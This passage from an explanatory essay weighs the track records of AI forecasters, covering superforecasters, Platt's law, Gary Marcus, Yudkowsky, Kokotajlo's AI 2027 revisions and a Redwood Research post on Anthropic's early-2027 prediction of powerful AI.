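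A single prediction is weak evidence of a forecaster's judgment. Forecasters who give 2.3% to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen, so the superforecasters' mistake about the Olympiad doesn't by itself show that they were poor judges. The mistake is stronger evidence because the forecasts for the mathematics test were wrong in the same direction, as were most of the recent forecasts that Todd examined.

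The table is also a selection of famous mistakes, and people remember striking errors better than dull successes. Forecasting tournaments allow a fairer comparison, because the same people answer many questions in advance and every answer is scored. But most of the questions are about the next few years, so the results provide little evidence about who is good at predicting AI decades ahead.

The science writer Charles Platt suggested that people always predict human-level AI in about 30 years, a pattern known as Platt's law. If that is true, their forecasts may depend more on which dates sound reasonable than on anything about AI. Yudkowsky notes that Cotra's median fits the pattern suspiciously well, since her 2020 report rounded it to 2050. Other forecasts fit less well. Moravec's date was 22 years ahead, as was the date Ray Kurzweil gave in 2001 for an affordable computer as powerful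 as a brain. According to Alexander, Matthew Barnett analyzed past forecasts and found only a loose fit, with a median of 25 years when he left out predictions of dates after 2100.

Sceptics have also been wrong about when existing methods would stop working. Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. Anyone who took that title as a forecast would have been badly misled, because a year later OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model than its predecessors. Marcus had argued for combining neural networks with symbolic methods, though, and he can fairly point out that some of AI's later successes in mathematics relied on symbolic tools such as Lean.

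Enthusiasts can make the same mistake. In 2021 Yudkowsky suspected that larger versions of GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level of GPT-4. Later models went far beyond that level, but developers also trained them by reinforcement learning, so nobody has tested his exact claim. Although he expected AGI well before 2050, he underestimated the method that has brought AI closest to it.

Kokotajlo has one of the better forecasting records. In 2021 he wrote a scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026, and Williams says it has held up surprisingly well. The later scenario *AI 2027* was too fast, at least at first. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* adjusted it for the slower progress observed, which put the leap from automated programming to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By November 2026, METR's findings had persuaded the forecasters to move their dates earlier again.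 These revisions show that they respond to evidence, but also that a year of news can move their dates by a year or more.

Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. The post praises the company for making a prediction at all, but criticizes it for being imprecise and for not including intermediate predictions to check along the way. If Anthropic is wrong, that will damage its record as a forecaster, but it will be much weaker evidence against superintelligence by 2030, because the predicted date could be too early by months or by decades.
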